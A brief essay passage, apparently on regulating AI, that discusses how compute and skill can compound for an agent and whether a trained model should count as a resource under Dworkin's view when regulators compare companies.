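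Resources and skill can also increase each other. An agent could use computing time to improve its skill, then use that skill to earn money for more computing time. An early lead in either could therefore grow into a lead in both, and a single comparison would not show how quickly this was happening.

Someone who shares Dworkin's view could reply that skill is itself a resource. This reply is more natural for AI than for people, because a trained model is a file that a company can own, copy or sell. A regulator could list the model alongside the company's chips and money. But to compare that company with one that has a different model and more chips, the regulator would still have to find out what each model can do with its company's chips.
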